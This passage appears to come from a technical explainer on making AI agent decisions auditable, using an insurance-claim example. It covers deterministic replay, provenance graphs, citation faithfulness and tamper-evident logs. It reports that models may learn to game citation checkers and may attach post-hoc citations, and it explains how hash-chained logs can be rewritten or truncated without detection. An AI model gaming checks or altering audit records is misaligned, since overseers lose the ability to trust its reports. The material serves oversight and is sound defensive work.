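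The same request can also get different answers when the server processes it alone. *Same Request, Different Answer (2026)* sent every request alone and examined the effect of reusing stored computations for the beginning of a prompt. Reuse changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, and therefore how it groups the sums. This caching reduces the computation needed to process whole policies in prompts, but it can also make the answers less repeatable.

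For a clear-cut claim, this may change only the wording. Joshi and colleagues note that final answers are often much more stable than the text around them. They also cite tests by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs. For a borderline claim, the load on the server could change whether the insurer pays.

### Remedies and what they cost

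*Batch-invariant kernels* add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention over 1,000 stored tokens, an ordinary kernel might split the tokens into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts when the server is busier. A batch-invariant kernel always makes three parts of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, batch-invariant kernels took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

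SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, soon added a faster deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that requests took 34 percent longer on average with its two best attention kernels. LMSYS measured this with prompt caching off, so the figure is a poor guide for servers that rely on caching. The slowdown also affects every request in the batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the total to about 415.

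*LLM-42* avoids that by checking tokens after the model generates them. The model first drafts a window of, for example, 64 tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient. It then recomputes all 64 positions in one pass of fixed size, so it always adds numbers in the same order. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the token there with the recomputed one, discards the rest and resumes drafting. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones, since small errors in them could affect later tokens. Users receive only checked tokens, and requests that don't need repeatability skip the check. When one request in 11 needed repeatability, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second.

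Measurements of how often the software has to throw tokens away vary widely. Gond and colleagues measured 0.32 percent on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured 17.94 percent on ShareGPT with a Qwen model of the same size, and 45.41 percent with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Both teams used 64-token windows in these tests. Under live traffic, Gond and colleagues measured 6.81 percent with 32-token windows and 46.41 percent with 256-token windows. The load and the model both seem to affect the rate, so an insurer would have to measure it on its own server.

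*CoRun*, Zhao and colleagues' system, keeps the batch size constant instead. Most fast kernels give a request the same result in any slot of a batch as long as the total size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in batches of exactly 256 slots, filling empty ones with dummy tokens. It produced 15 to 324 percent more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels on three large models, but it is still slower than ordinary serving. In one measurement, a generation step took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun, 19.4 with ordinary serving and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels.

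CoRun's empirical test was light, covering 32 prompts per model with at most eight output tokens each, while the Feynman texts first diverged at token 103. Most of the support comes from a mathematical proof, which assumes that a request's slot doesn't affect the kernels' results. Padding also wastes most of the work on a quiet server, and CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels with a single active request and more than 64 slots. It would suit an insurer rerunning 400 old claims overnight, while LLM-42 would suit a few claims mixed in with other daytime traffic.

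A setting called "deterministic" may not cover every case. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the prompt was split into chunks, and how the cache was used. The batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another serving program, produced identical logits in all 784 comparisons on a Llama model, but in none of the 90 comparisons on Gemma3-4B that varied the chunks. Different logits can still produce the same text, but they don't guarantee it.

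Vosti, the engine Qin and colleagues built, produced matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved its repeatability with a proof checker. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and it covers only a fixed configuration on a single GPU. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but reads prompts more slowly, which makes it a poor fit for reading 28,000-token policies and writing short decisions.

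Generation can be repeatable at temperatures above zero. *The Token Not Taken (2026)* separates the randomness of sampling, which a seed can fix, from numerical differences, which need the remedies above. SGLang combines seeded sampling with those remedies. It derives a random number gᵢ for each token from the request's seed and picks the token with the highest zᵢ/T + gᵢ, where zᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. With identical logits, the same seed always gives the same text.

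Setting the seed for each run also answers much of the case against determinism, because an insurer can run the claim with 100 different seeds and still reproduce each of the 100 answers. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model defines a distribution over answers, and that testing a single fixed answer per prompt hides rare but dangerous ones. They are right about testing, since if a model misreads clause 7.3 in 5 percent of runs, one run will probably miss the error.

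### Three kinds of replay

Engineers use the word "replay" for procedures that establish quite different things:

| Kind of replay | What runs again | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading recorded outputs | Nothing | What the log contains for each step | Whether the log is true and complete |
| Re-running the deterministic parts | Search, harness and checks, using the model's recorded text | Whether that text leads to the recorded actions | Why the model wrote it |
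| Re-running the model | The model, on the recorded input | Whether, or how often, it gives the same answer | What caused the original answer, unless the whole setup is repeatable |

*Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)* documents the second kind in Bernstein, a program that coordinates AI agents. During the original run, Bernstein stores every model response under a hash of the model's name, prompt, provider, temperature and maximum length. During the replay, it serves these responses in their original order while the rest of the software runs again. If any of the five inputs has changed, no stored response matches, and the run stops instead of calling the live model. Bernstein also keeps a hash chain of events that leaves out clock times, so two identical runs end in the same hash, and comparing the chains of two different runs can locate the first step that differs.

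Suppose the insurer replays the wrong payment of 3,800 euros this way, with a dummy in place of the payment service so that the money isn't sent again. The recorded draft reads "not covered", and the recorded payment call follows. If the checker now blocks the call, its rules were adequate, and the investigator should look for a way the call could have bypassed the checker, or find out whether the checker was different or switched off in March. The replay doesn't need to run a model, so it still works years later.

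A misread clause calls for the third kind. If the model outputs "covered" in 30 of 100 new runs on the same input, the misreading is a recurring weakness that probably affects other claims too. If none of the 100 runs produces it, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

With a hosted model, the third kind may be unavailable. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that a vendor can change or withdraw a remote model. OpenAI stops accepting requests for a model through its standard interface after the model's shutdown date. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for gpt-5-2025-08-07, which is 16 months after the date in the model's name, and an insurance dispute can easily last longer than that.

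Even while a model is available, its provider may not let customers repeat a run exactly. Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default for Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer can't request temperature zero. OpenAI has offered a seed and a "system fingerprint" that helps customers notice changes on its side, but according to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" output. Recorded reasoning can also be an obstacle. Some models return blocks of intermediate reasoning that the harness sends back with the next request, and Anthropic says only Claude Fable 5.1 or a newer model can read the blocks Fable 5.1 produced.

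Providers may also shorten or rewrite a long conversation on their own servers, in which case the logged input differs from what the model processed. Bernstein records these changes when the provider reports them. When it can't observe them, it records that too, so that readers don't take an empty list of changes to mean the input was unchanged.

An insurer that needs to re-run the model years later can choose one with downloadable weights and store the weights, the serving software and its settings. It would also have to keep the same type of GPU, since neither CoRun nor Vosti guarantees identical results across different hardware. With a hosted model, the insurer should assume it will have only the recorded text.

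### The same wrong passage every time

A repeatable search can still return irrelevant passages, miss relevant ones or retrieve a false document. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used an exact index and fixed settings to answer 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The search found the right paragraph 73 percent of the time when it returned two passages per question and 83 percent when it returned five, and repeating it would produce the same misses.

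Muthyam split the paragraphs into pieces and discarded those of 20 tokens or fewer, which removed some answers before any search began. With pieces of 80 tokens, this made 23 of the 500 questions unanswerable, compared with 3 at 140 tokens. The exception in clause 7.3 could be lost in the same way if "This does not apply to hidden leaks reported within 14 days" became a short piece of its own. The search would then always return the exclusion without its exception. A customer who had reported a hidden leak after ten days would be wrongly refused, and every replay on the same index would give the same result.

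Repeating a search doesn't make its sources more truthful either. If the plumber's report is forged, the system will fetch the same forgery with the same fingerprint each time. Repeatable generation doesn't ensure correct output, either. Qin and colleagues observe that an engine that always outputs token number zero would fully meet their definition of determinism.

Repeatable mistakes are easier to fix, though. The insurer can change the length of the pieces, rerun the old queries against the same documents and attribute every difference in the results to that change.

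## Recording where each statement and action came from

A log of the kitchen-floor claim lists events in order: the search ran, the model drafted a decision, and the payment service transferred 3,800 euros. The order alone doesn't show which clause the decision was based on or where the amount in the payment call came from. Tracing these requires links between log entries, and a reader needs to know what each link means and who asserted it.

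### Entities, activities and spans

The usual vocabulary for such links is the PROV data model, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, before language-model agents existed. PROV has three kinds of node. An *entity* is a thing with content, such as clause 7.3 or a draft decision. An *activity* happens over a period of time, such as a search. An *agent*, in PROV's sense, is the person, organisation or program responsible. Links connect the nodes. For example, the drafting activity used clause 7.3 and generated the decision, and the quotation in the decision derives from the clause.

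OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, records each operation as a *span*, with its name, its start and end times, and the span that started it. A *trace* collects all the spans of one request. An engineer can use a trace to see how long a payment call took and which step started it. Developers can attach other data to a span, but the standard doesn't define a link for showing that a particular clause justifies a decision.

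A trace of one run also doesn't show how the system came to be configured that way. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the release and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment logs and emails. The insurer should likewise record who set the 5,000-euro limit and when, and store with each run the identifiers of the model, prompt, rules and index in use at the time.

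### Nine relations in four families

The survey of agent tracing by Wang and colleagues combines these traditions. It represents a run as a graph whose nodes are either items with content or steps that happened, and it allows nine kinds of link between them:

| Family | Relation | When the link holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use | The harness supplied the item to the step | The drafting step received clause 7.3 |
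| | Generate | The step produced the item | The search returned clause 7.3 |
| | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A corrected decision overwrote the first |
| Causal | Trigger | Without the source, the step would not have happened | The decision "covered" led to a payment call |
| | Depend on | Without the source, the step would have gone differently | Another invoice would have changed the amount |
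| Derivation | Derive | One text is a transformation of another | The draft summarises the plumber's report |
| Semantic | Support | If the source is true, it gives enough reason to accept the claim | The dates on the form support "reported after 28 days" |
| | Contradict | The two contents cannot both be true | One letter describes a sudden burst, the plumber a slow drip |
| | Invalidate | Later evidence with enough authority makes an item unusable | An amendment overrides a stored note about the deadline |

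Each family of links needs different evidence. Procedural links can usually be read from the harness's log. Establishing a causal link normally requires removing or changing the source and running the step again. A derivation requires comparing two texts, and a semantic link requires judging what they mean. The relations "use", "generate" and "derive" come from PROV unchanged, and four others are more specific versions of PROV relations. "Support" and "contradict" have no PROV counterpart, because PROV describes how things came about and does not compare their contents.

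The survey's main distinction is between influence and support. A tool's output can change a decision without justifying it, and a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. A clause can support a decision even if no agent ever read it. Whether it does depends only on the text of the clause, the text of the decision, and how strong a reason has to be, which reviewers must agree on before they start.

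### Instrumented, inferred and declared links

Every link in the survey's graph also has an origin. The software emits *instrumented* links as it runs, a person or model assigns *inferred* links afterwards, and the agent asserts *declared* links. A harness can log every item it hands to a step, so use and generate links are always instrumented. Logging cannot produce depend-on links, which concern what would have happened otherwise, or support links, which require a judgement.

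A model's citation is a declared support link. When the model writes "see clause 7.3", the harness can log that the model wrote it, but the log is not evidence that the clause supports the decision or that the model relied on it. Stated reasoning, such as "the leak was hidden, so the exception applies", is also text the model wrote, not an observation of the computation behind the decision.

Qian and Ge (2026) point out a further problem in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, which is that the audited system produces much of the material for its own audit. Even if nobody intends to deceive, a model rewarded in training for answers that look well sourced may learn to produce citations that satisfy a checker without becoming more accurate.

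### The graph of one wrong payment

Suppose the model misread clause 7.3 and the insurer paid the 3,800 euros. The claim file also contained a colleague's note: "Long-standing customer, please settle quickly." The draft makes two claims. It cites clause 7.3 for the claim that the policy covers hidden leaks however late the customer reports them, and it concludes that the policy covers this loss. The main links are:

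| From | Link | To | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | generates | Clause 7.3 | Instrumented |
| Drafting step | uses | Clause 7.3, claim form, note | Instrumented |
| Drafting step | generates | Both claims | Instrumented |
| Clause 7.3 | supports | "Late reports are covered" | Declared, by the citation |
| Clause 7.3 | contradicts | "Late reports are covered" | Inferred, by a reviewer |
| "Late reports are covered" | supports | "This loss is covered" | Inferred, by a reviewer |
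| Drafting step | depends on | Note | Inferred, by reruns without the note |
| "This loss is covered" | triggers | Payment call | Inferred, by reruns with the opposite decision |

The model declared that clause 7.3 supports its reading, but the reviewer found that the clause contradicts it. The survey defines a citation error as a declared support link that no reviewer or judge has confirmed. If the insurer stored declared and confirmed links alike as "support", it couldn't count its citation errors. The false reading still supports the conclusion, because support only means that the conclusion would be reasonable if the reading were true.

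The note influenced the decision but doesn't support it. Suppose the model answers "covered" in most reruns with the note and "not covered" in most reruns without it. The insurer then knows that the note changed the answer, and can keep such notes out of the model's input. But it couldn't use the note to justify paying or to settle a dispute about what the policy covers.

In such a dispute, a reader may want to see only the evidence. Wang and colleagues define a projection, a rule that computes this evidence-only view from the full graph. It keeps the semantic and derivation links and drops the procedural and causal ones. It also adds a *candidate* link from an item to a claim if content could have flowed between them through a step and the graph has no support or invalidate link between them. A candidate link means only that the item was available.

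In the example, the projection keeps the citation, the reviewer's contradiction and the support between the two claims. It adds candidate links from the claim form and the note to both claims, and from clause 7.3 to the conclusion. It drops the dependence on the note, so the note looks no different from the form. Very different runs can also have the same evidence view. The insurer should therefore store the full graph and compute the evidence view when someone needs it.

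### Quotations that the model never writes

A quotation is the finest-grained link in common use, connecting a few words of output to a few words of a source. Its wording is also something ordinary software can guarantee. In 2024, Matthew Yeung and colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a method called deterministic quoting:

1. Software splits the documents into paragraphs and gives each one a unique identifier.
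2. The model receives the paragraphs together with their identifiers.
3. Wherever the model wants to quote, it writes an identifier and the quotation.
4. Software discards the model's version of the quotation and looks up the identifier in a database.
5. If the identifier exists, the software inserts the stored paragraph in a coloured box. If not, it treats the quotation as invalid.

The text in the box has never passed through the model, so the invented deadline of "40 days" could not appear there, although the model could still write it in the surrounding prose. This guarantee assumes that the lookup works, that readers can tell the box from the prose, and that each identifier leads to the right text. Invetech mentions duplicate titles and multiple revisions of one document as practical difficulties. An identifier that includes the document's fingerprint would distinguish the revisions,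 but the model could still choose the wrong one.

Invetech's only published figures come from a test of 60 questions on private data. The share of answers with hallucinations outside the box fell from 12 to 2 percent. The share with a relevant quotation rose from 90 to 92 percent, a difference of about one question. The test is too small to establish an improvement, but it gives no sign that the method makes answers worse.

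Other methods give weaker or different assurances. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) trained models to quote word for word from their training data, which increased exact quotation by up to 130 percent. This training makes exact quotation more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Deterministic, Model-Independent Grounding-Integrity Mechanisms for Retrieval-Augmented and Agentic Language-Model Systems* (Wenzel, 2026) describes software that detects and removes citations that don't lead to a registered source. This check establishes that a cited source exists, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

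### Exact words from the wrong passage

Extractive systems go further by leaving out the model's prose. VerbatimRAG, an open-source framework from 2025, searches for documents, marks the passages that seem to answer the question, and returns only those passages, word for word. Either a large language model or a much smaller classifier can mark the passages.

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. To test the marking step, they took 20 computer-generated queries and the top five passages for each, and highlighted the relevant text by hand. Of the 100 passages, 53 contained nothing relevant. The best system, a classifier with 150 million parameters, found about 45 percent of the relevant words, and about 65 percent of the words it marked were relevant. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures,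 was 53.6 out of 100. GLM-5, the best of the large language models, scored 48.7.

The paper calls the method "hallucination-free", which is true of the wording, but the text a system marks can still be irrelevant to the query. One query was for the number of training examples after downsampling in hate speech research. A retrieved passage contained many statistics about such a dataset but didn't mention downsampling, and four of the tested systems still marked text in it. The scores are rough because the researchers annotated only 100 passages, describe the task as subjective and couldn't properly measure how much annotators agreed. Some of the apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

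For an insurer, quoting too little may be worse than quoting too much. A letter could quote the exclusion in clause 7.3 exactly but omit the exception for hidden leaks. It could also quote clause 4.2 exactly when clause 7.3 decides the claim. Even the full text of clause 7.3 can't justify a refusal without the two dates from the claim form. Shorter quotations are quicker to check but easier to take out of context. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) aims for citations shorter than a sentence that still contain enough to verify the answer. In a policy with numbered clauses, quoting the whole clause is safer.

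### How often citations support their claims

In measurements from several fields, a working link was a poor sign that a claim was supported. SourceCheckup tested whether the sources cited in medical answers supported the statements that cited them. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even when the model used retrieval. The article adds that a source may support a claim but still be inadequate for the reader's purpose, as an expired policy would be.

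*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. A program extracted each citation from the models' reports and fetched the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. The share of supported claims ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

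More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and topical relevance stayed above 92 percent. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining many sources.

The strict scoring probably makes the absolute figures too low. If a citation stood at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including ones the model may not have meant it to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. These rules were the same at every search depth, so they can explain the fall only if longer research also led to longer stretches of text between citations.

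Other tests give different results. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 percent for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses tasks from real users of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. These differences must come partly from different models and definitions, so none of these figures is a general error rate for citations. An agent that reads one policy and one claim file also has far fewer sources to confuse than one that searches the web.

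In systems with several agents, a mistake in the final report may have started earlier, for example when one agent summarised a page wrongly and another repeated the summary. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore samples sentences from every agent in a research system and calculates a separate error rate for each agent. This requires a log that keeps the intermediate texts and the links between them.

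### Whether the model relied on the source it cited

A citation can be correct even though the model never used the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*, where the model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that fits. They reported that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model had not relied on the cited source.

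In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a control that the original lacked. A model answered a question from five passages, citing one passage per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, left the cited passage in place, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, citing the article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

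To find out how much of this the planted words cause, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without them:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

One version of the test plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The new answers cited that passage somewhere in 79 to 90 percent of cases, but in the control, which leaves out the planted words, the rate was 100 percent. The high rate therefore reflects only how the researchers chose the passage and isn't evidence of post-rationalization.

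In the main version, the planted words drew the citation in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is small by current standards. Three search agents trained from it with rewards for correct answers did no better. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 percentage points, so a smaller improvement is still possible.

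Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. This slightly overstates the result, because the test measures how easily bait can move a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A citation that moves was poor evidence of where the answer came from, but one that stays may still be a rationalization, since the model could have answered from memory and picked the best match both times. The result does show that a model may cite a passage for its matching words even when the real source is available. Such matches are common in insurance policies, which repeat the same phrases in many clauses.

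A correct citation, however the model arrived at it, is enough to decide whether the insurer owes the money. But the insurer needs to know what the model relied on to predict what the agent will do with the next claim, and a rerun without clause 7.3 is better evidence of that than any citation.

### How much detail to record

Existing tools mostly cover the instrumented part of the graph. PROV-AGENT (Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model to agents' prompts, responses, decisions and tool calls. The insurer could use it to store the search, the draft and the payment call as activities, and the clauses and the decision as entities. AgentTrace (2026) sorts records into operational, cognitive and contextual logs. Any model reasoning in the cognitive log is still only a declaration. The survey found no report that either tool protects its records against later changes, for example with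 a hash chain or a second writer.

Builders can record whole runs, steps, tool calls, the individual arguments of a call, claims or single tokens. The survey argues against logging everything as finely as the budget allows. Even token-level logs would not record which items depend on or support others. The survey recommends logging each step and using the rest of the budget for the ability to rerun steps and for a human review procedure. For payments, the insurer should also record the source of each argument. A log that records only "payment tool called" would not show that the account number came from an email instead of the customer's record. These source links can also carry labels that restrict what the agent may do with untrusted text.

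Storing provenance records is usually a much smaller burden than having people review them. At about four bytes per token, a 28,000-token policy takes up 112 kilobytes. If the agent calls the model 20 times per claim and the harness logs the full input each time, 100,000 claims produce about 224 gigabytes for the policy text alone. Storing each document once and logging its fingerprint would remove nearly all of that. At five minutes per claim, reviewing the support links in all 100,000 claims would take more than 8,000 hours, while reviewing a random sample of 400 would take about 33 hours.

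Qian and Ge show how links can also make checking faster. In their invented example, an agent reports that its method scored 58.1 on a mathematics test, compared with 52.3 for an older one. A reviewer who reruns the new method for 40 minutes will confirm the 58.1 but miss the error, which is that the two scores come from different versions of the test. If each score has a link to its settings, comparing the settings takes about three seconds. Similarly, an insurer's reviewer could compare the edition of a quoted clause with the date of the loss before reading any of the agent's reasoning.

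Privacy is harder to manage because a full trace of a claim may contain medical letters, bank details, passwords and remarks about the customer, copied into a system that engineers search when looking for errors. The survey recommends recording less, restricting access, encrypting traces and setting deletion dates. The insurer could keep personal documents in a separate store and put only their fingerprints in the trace. After it deletes a document, the links to it remain but nobody can check its contents, so deletion dates should allow for the period when a customer can dispute the decision. Fingerprints also give little protection to short, predictable data such as account numbers, because an attacker can compute the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match.

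### No test of the complete chain

An insurer that builds such a graph will find no standard test for it. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that covers the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final action and its repair. Citation benchmarks provide correct answers for which sources support a claim, untrusted-data benchmarks for how a source influenced an action, and debugging benchmarks for which step caused a failure. Each covers one relation out of nine, and none scores whether a system can use its records to repair the damage. Wang and colleagues built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works, and no independent coder checked the ratings, so they may have missed a suitable benchmark.

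A test needs runs with known links, which more tasks of the same kind would not provide. More than one graph can be defensible for the same run. For instance, reviewers may disagree on whether a clause that the model received but didn't need counts as a dependency. The survey suggests scoring each link separately and giving less weight to links on which reviewers disagree.

Meanwhile, the insurer can test parts of its own graph. A program can check, without an outside answer, whether any run used an edition of a policy after an amendment had invalidated it. The insurer can also plant notes in test files, rerun the cases repeatedly to establish which notes change the decision, and count how many of those dependencies its tracing method finds. Completeness is the hardest property to test, because a missing event leaves nothing in the trace to examine. The survey proposes a reference harness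 that records everything in a controlled run, so that the insurer can compare its ordinary trace with a full one.

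## Protecting the record against alteration and omission

The insurer can use its records to explain the wrong payment in June only if nobody has rewritten them since March. Someone with access to the log could change "clauses 4.2 and 7.3" to "clause 4.2", which would make a misreading look like a failed search. Cryptography exposes such edits with little computation, but it can't recover an event that the harness never logged or correct one that it logged falsely. For that, the insurer needs a second record from a component outside the harness's control.

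### A chain of four entries

A hash chain computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint of the entry before it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls and logs its decisions in this form:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel i \parallel m_i)$$

H is the hash function, i the sequence number and mᵢ the content of the entry, and the bars mean that the software joins the three parts end to end. The log of the wrong payment might look like this, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters:

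| i | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search returned clauses 4.2 and 7.3 | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 2 | Draft decision: "covered" | 8c1f | 27ae |
| 3 | Check passed for 3,800 euros | 27ae | b093 |
| 4 | Payment of 3,800 euros sent | b093 | 51d6 |

Suppose someone removes clause 7.3 from entry 1. A program that recomputes the fingerprint gets e4b2 instead of 8c1f and reports the edit. If the editor also stores e4b2 in entry 1, the mismatch moves to entry 2, which still contains 8c1f. To hide the edit completely, the editor must recompute all four fingerprints. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can do this in a fraction of a second. The resulting chain is valid but ends in 9f70 instead of 51d6.

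Deleting entry 4 takes even less work. The other three entries still form a valid chain, and the log now reads as if the agent never sent the money. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, explains that nobody can detect the deletion from the chain alone, because the first entries of a valid chain always form a valid chain themselves. An auditor can detect it only if someone outside the system has kept the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. If 51d6 and the number four were on file, the auditor would notice both the rewritten chain and the shortened one.

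The auditor's program must also hash exactly the same bytes as the logger did. If two programs write the same entry with its fields in a different order, they get different hashes. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, therefore converts each entry to one fixed format before hashing it.

### Keys that change after every entry

A secret key makes rewriting harder, but an attacker who takes over the machine usually finds the key there. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, solved this for all entries written before the attack. The machine and a trusted server share a starting key A₀. For each entry, the machine extends a hash chain Y and computes a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that requires the current key. It then derives the next key with a one-way function F and erases the old one:

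$$Y_i = H(m_i \parallel Y_{i-1}), \qquad Z_i = \text{MAC}_{A_i}(Y_i), \qquad A_{i+1} = F(A_i)$$

An attacker who breaks in at entry 500 finds A₅₀₀ and can forge every entry from then on, but can't run F backwards to get A₄₉₉. The server can compute all the keys from A₀ and use them to check the older entries.

*A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) describes two weaknesses in logs protected by MACs. An attacker can still cut off the entries written just before the break-in, which an intruder has most reason to remove. An attacker can also alter entries that the server hasn't received yet. The altered log passes if the server checks only the last MAC, so the server detects the change only when it has the whole log and checks every MAC. The paper proposes combining the signatures of all entries into one value and erasing the individual signatures, so that verification fails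 if any entry is missing. However, checking a single entry then requires checking the whole log.

### Short proofs from Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes it possible to check one entry without the others. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is

$$R_4 = H\big(H(a \parallel b) \parallel H(c \parallel d)\big)$$

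To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the insurer gives the auditor the entry and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hash d and the combined hash H(a ∥ b). The auditor computes c from the entry, combines it with those two hashes and compares the result with the root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach reported a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, for which a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The customer in the kitchen-floor dispute could check the entries about her own claim without the insurer having to show her anyone else's.

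A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is H(R₄ ∥ S), where S is the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. An auditor who kept R₄ needs only S to confirm that the first four entries haven't changed. Proofs for logs of other lengths take a few more hashes, but their size grows only with the logarithm of the length.

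These proofs work only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will audit an entry can change it undetected. An operator could also keep two valid logs and show one to the customer and the other to the regulator. The customer and regulator can discover this by comparing roots, which is why Crosby and Wallach want the log's users to pass every new root to auditors at once.

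Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, applies this on a large scale to the certificates that identify websites, using public logs that anyone can monitor. A log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator.

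### Signatures, timestamps and anchors

A digital signature shows which key signed a root. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An insurer that signs its root every hour can't later deny having issued any of those roots. But if the harness holds the signing key, it can sign false entries too.

Human approvals need to be signed with a key that the system can't use. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) applies this to agents that have stopped and need permission to resume. The system assembles the evidence, and a named person signs both the evidence and the decision. The system can't forge the approval, the person can't deny giving it, and neither can change the evidence afterwards. The signature doesn't prevent a bad decision, and anyone who steals the key can sign too. If a claims handler has to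 approve a payment above the agent's limit, the handler's key belongs on a personal device rather than the harness's server, so that the system can't use it.

A trusted timestamp adds a date to a record. The method goes back to *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991). The insurer sends a hash of the record to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time without seeing the record. In one version, the service also links each timestamp to the one before, which makes backdating difficult even for the service. A timestamp shows only that the record existed by that time. If the insurer invented a log entry on 1 May for an event in March, the entry could get a valid timestamp from May but not one from March.

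Sending roots to an outside party at regular intervals is called anchoring. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, group events into batches, build a Merkle tree with root Mₜ for batch t, and publish

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

Since each published value depends on the one before, removing a whole batch leaves a visible gap. In a test of this design on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, with tampering at ten positions, a bare hash chain detected nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. Merkle roots detected all ten, but only anchoring exposed a second, internally valid version of the log. Logging an event took about 48 microseconds instead of 20, a negligible increase compared with the time a language model call takes.

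Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. They project that publishing one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain. At those fees, publishing one root a minute for a year would cost about $1,200 on the secondary network and $3.6 million on the main chain. Publishing less often is cheaper but gives an attacker more time to rewrite entries before a published root covers them.

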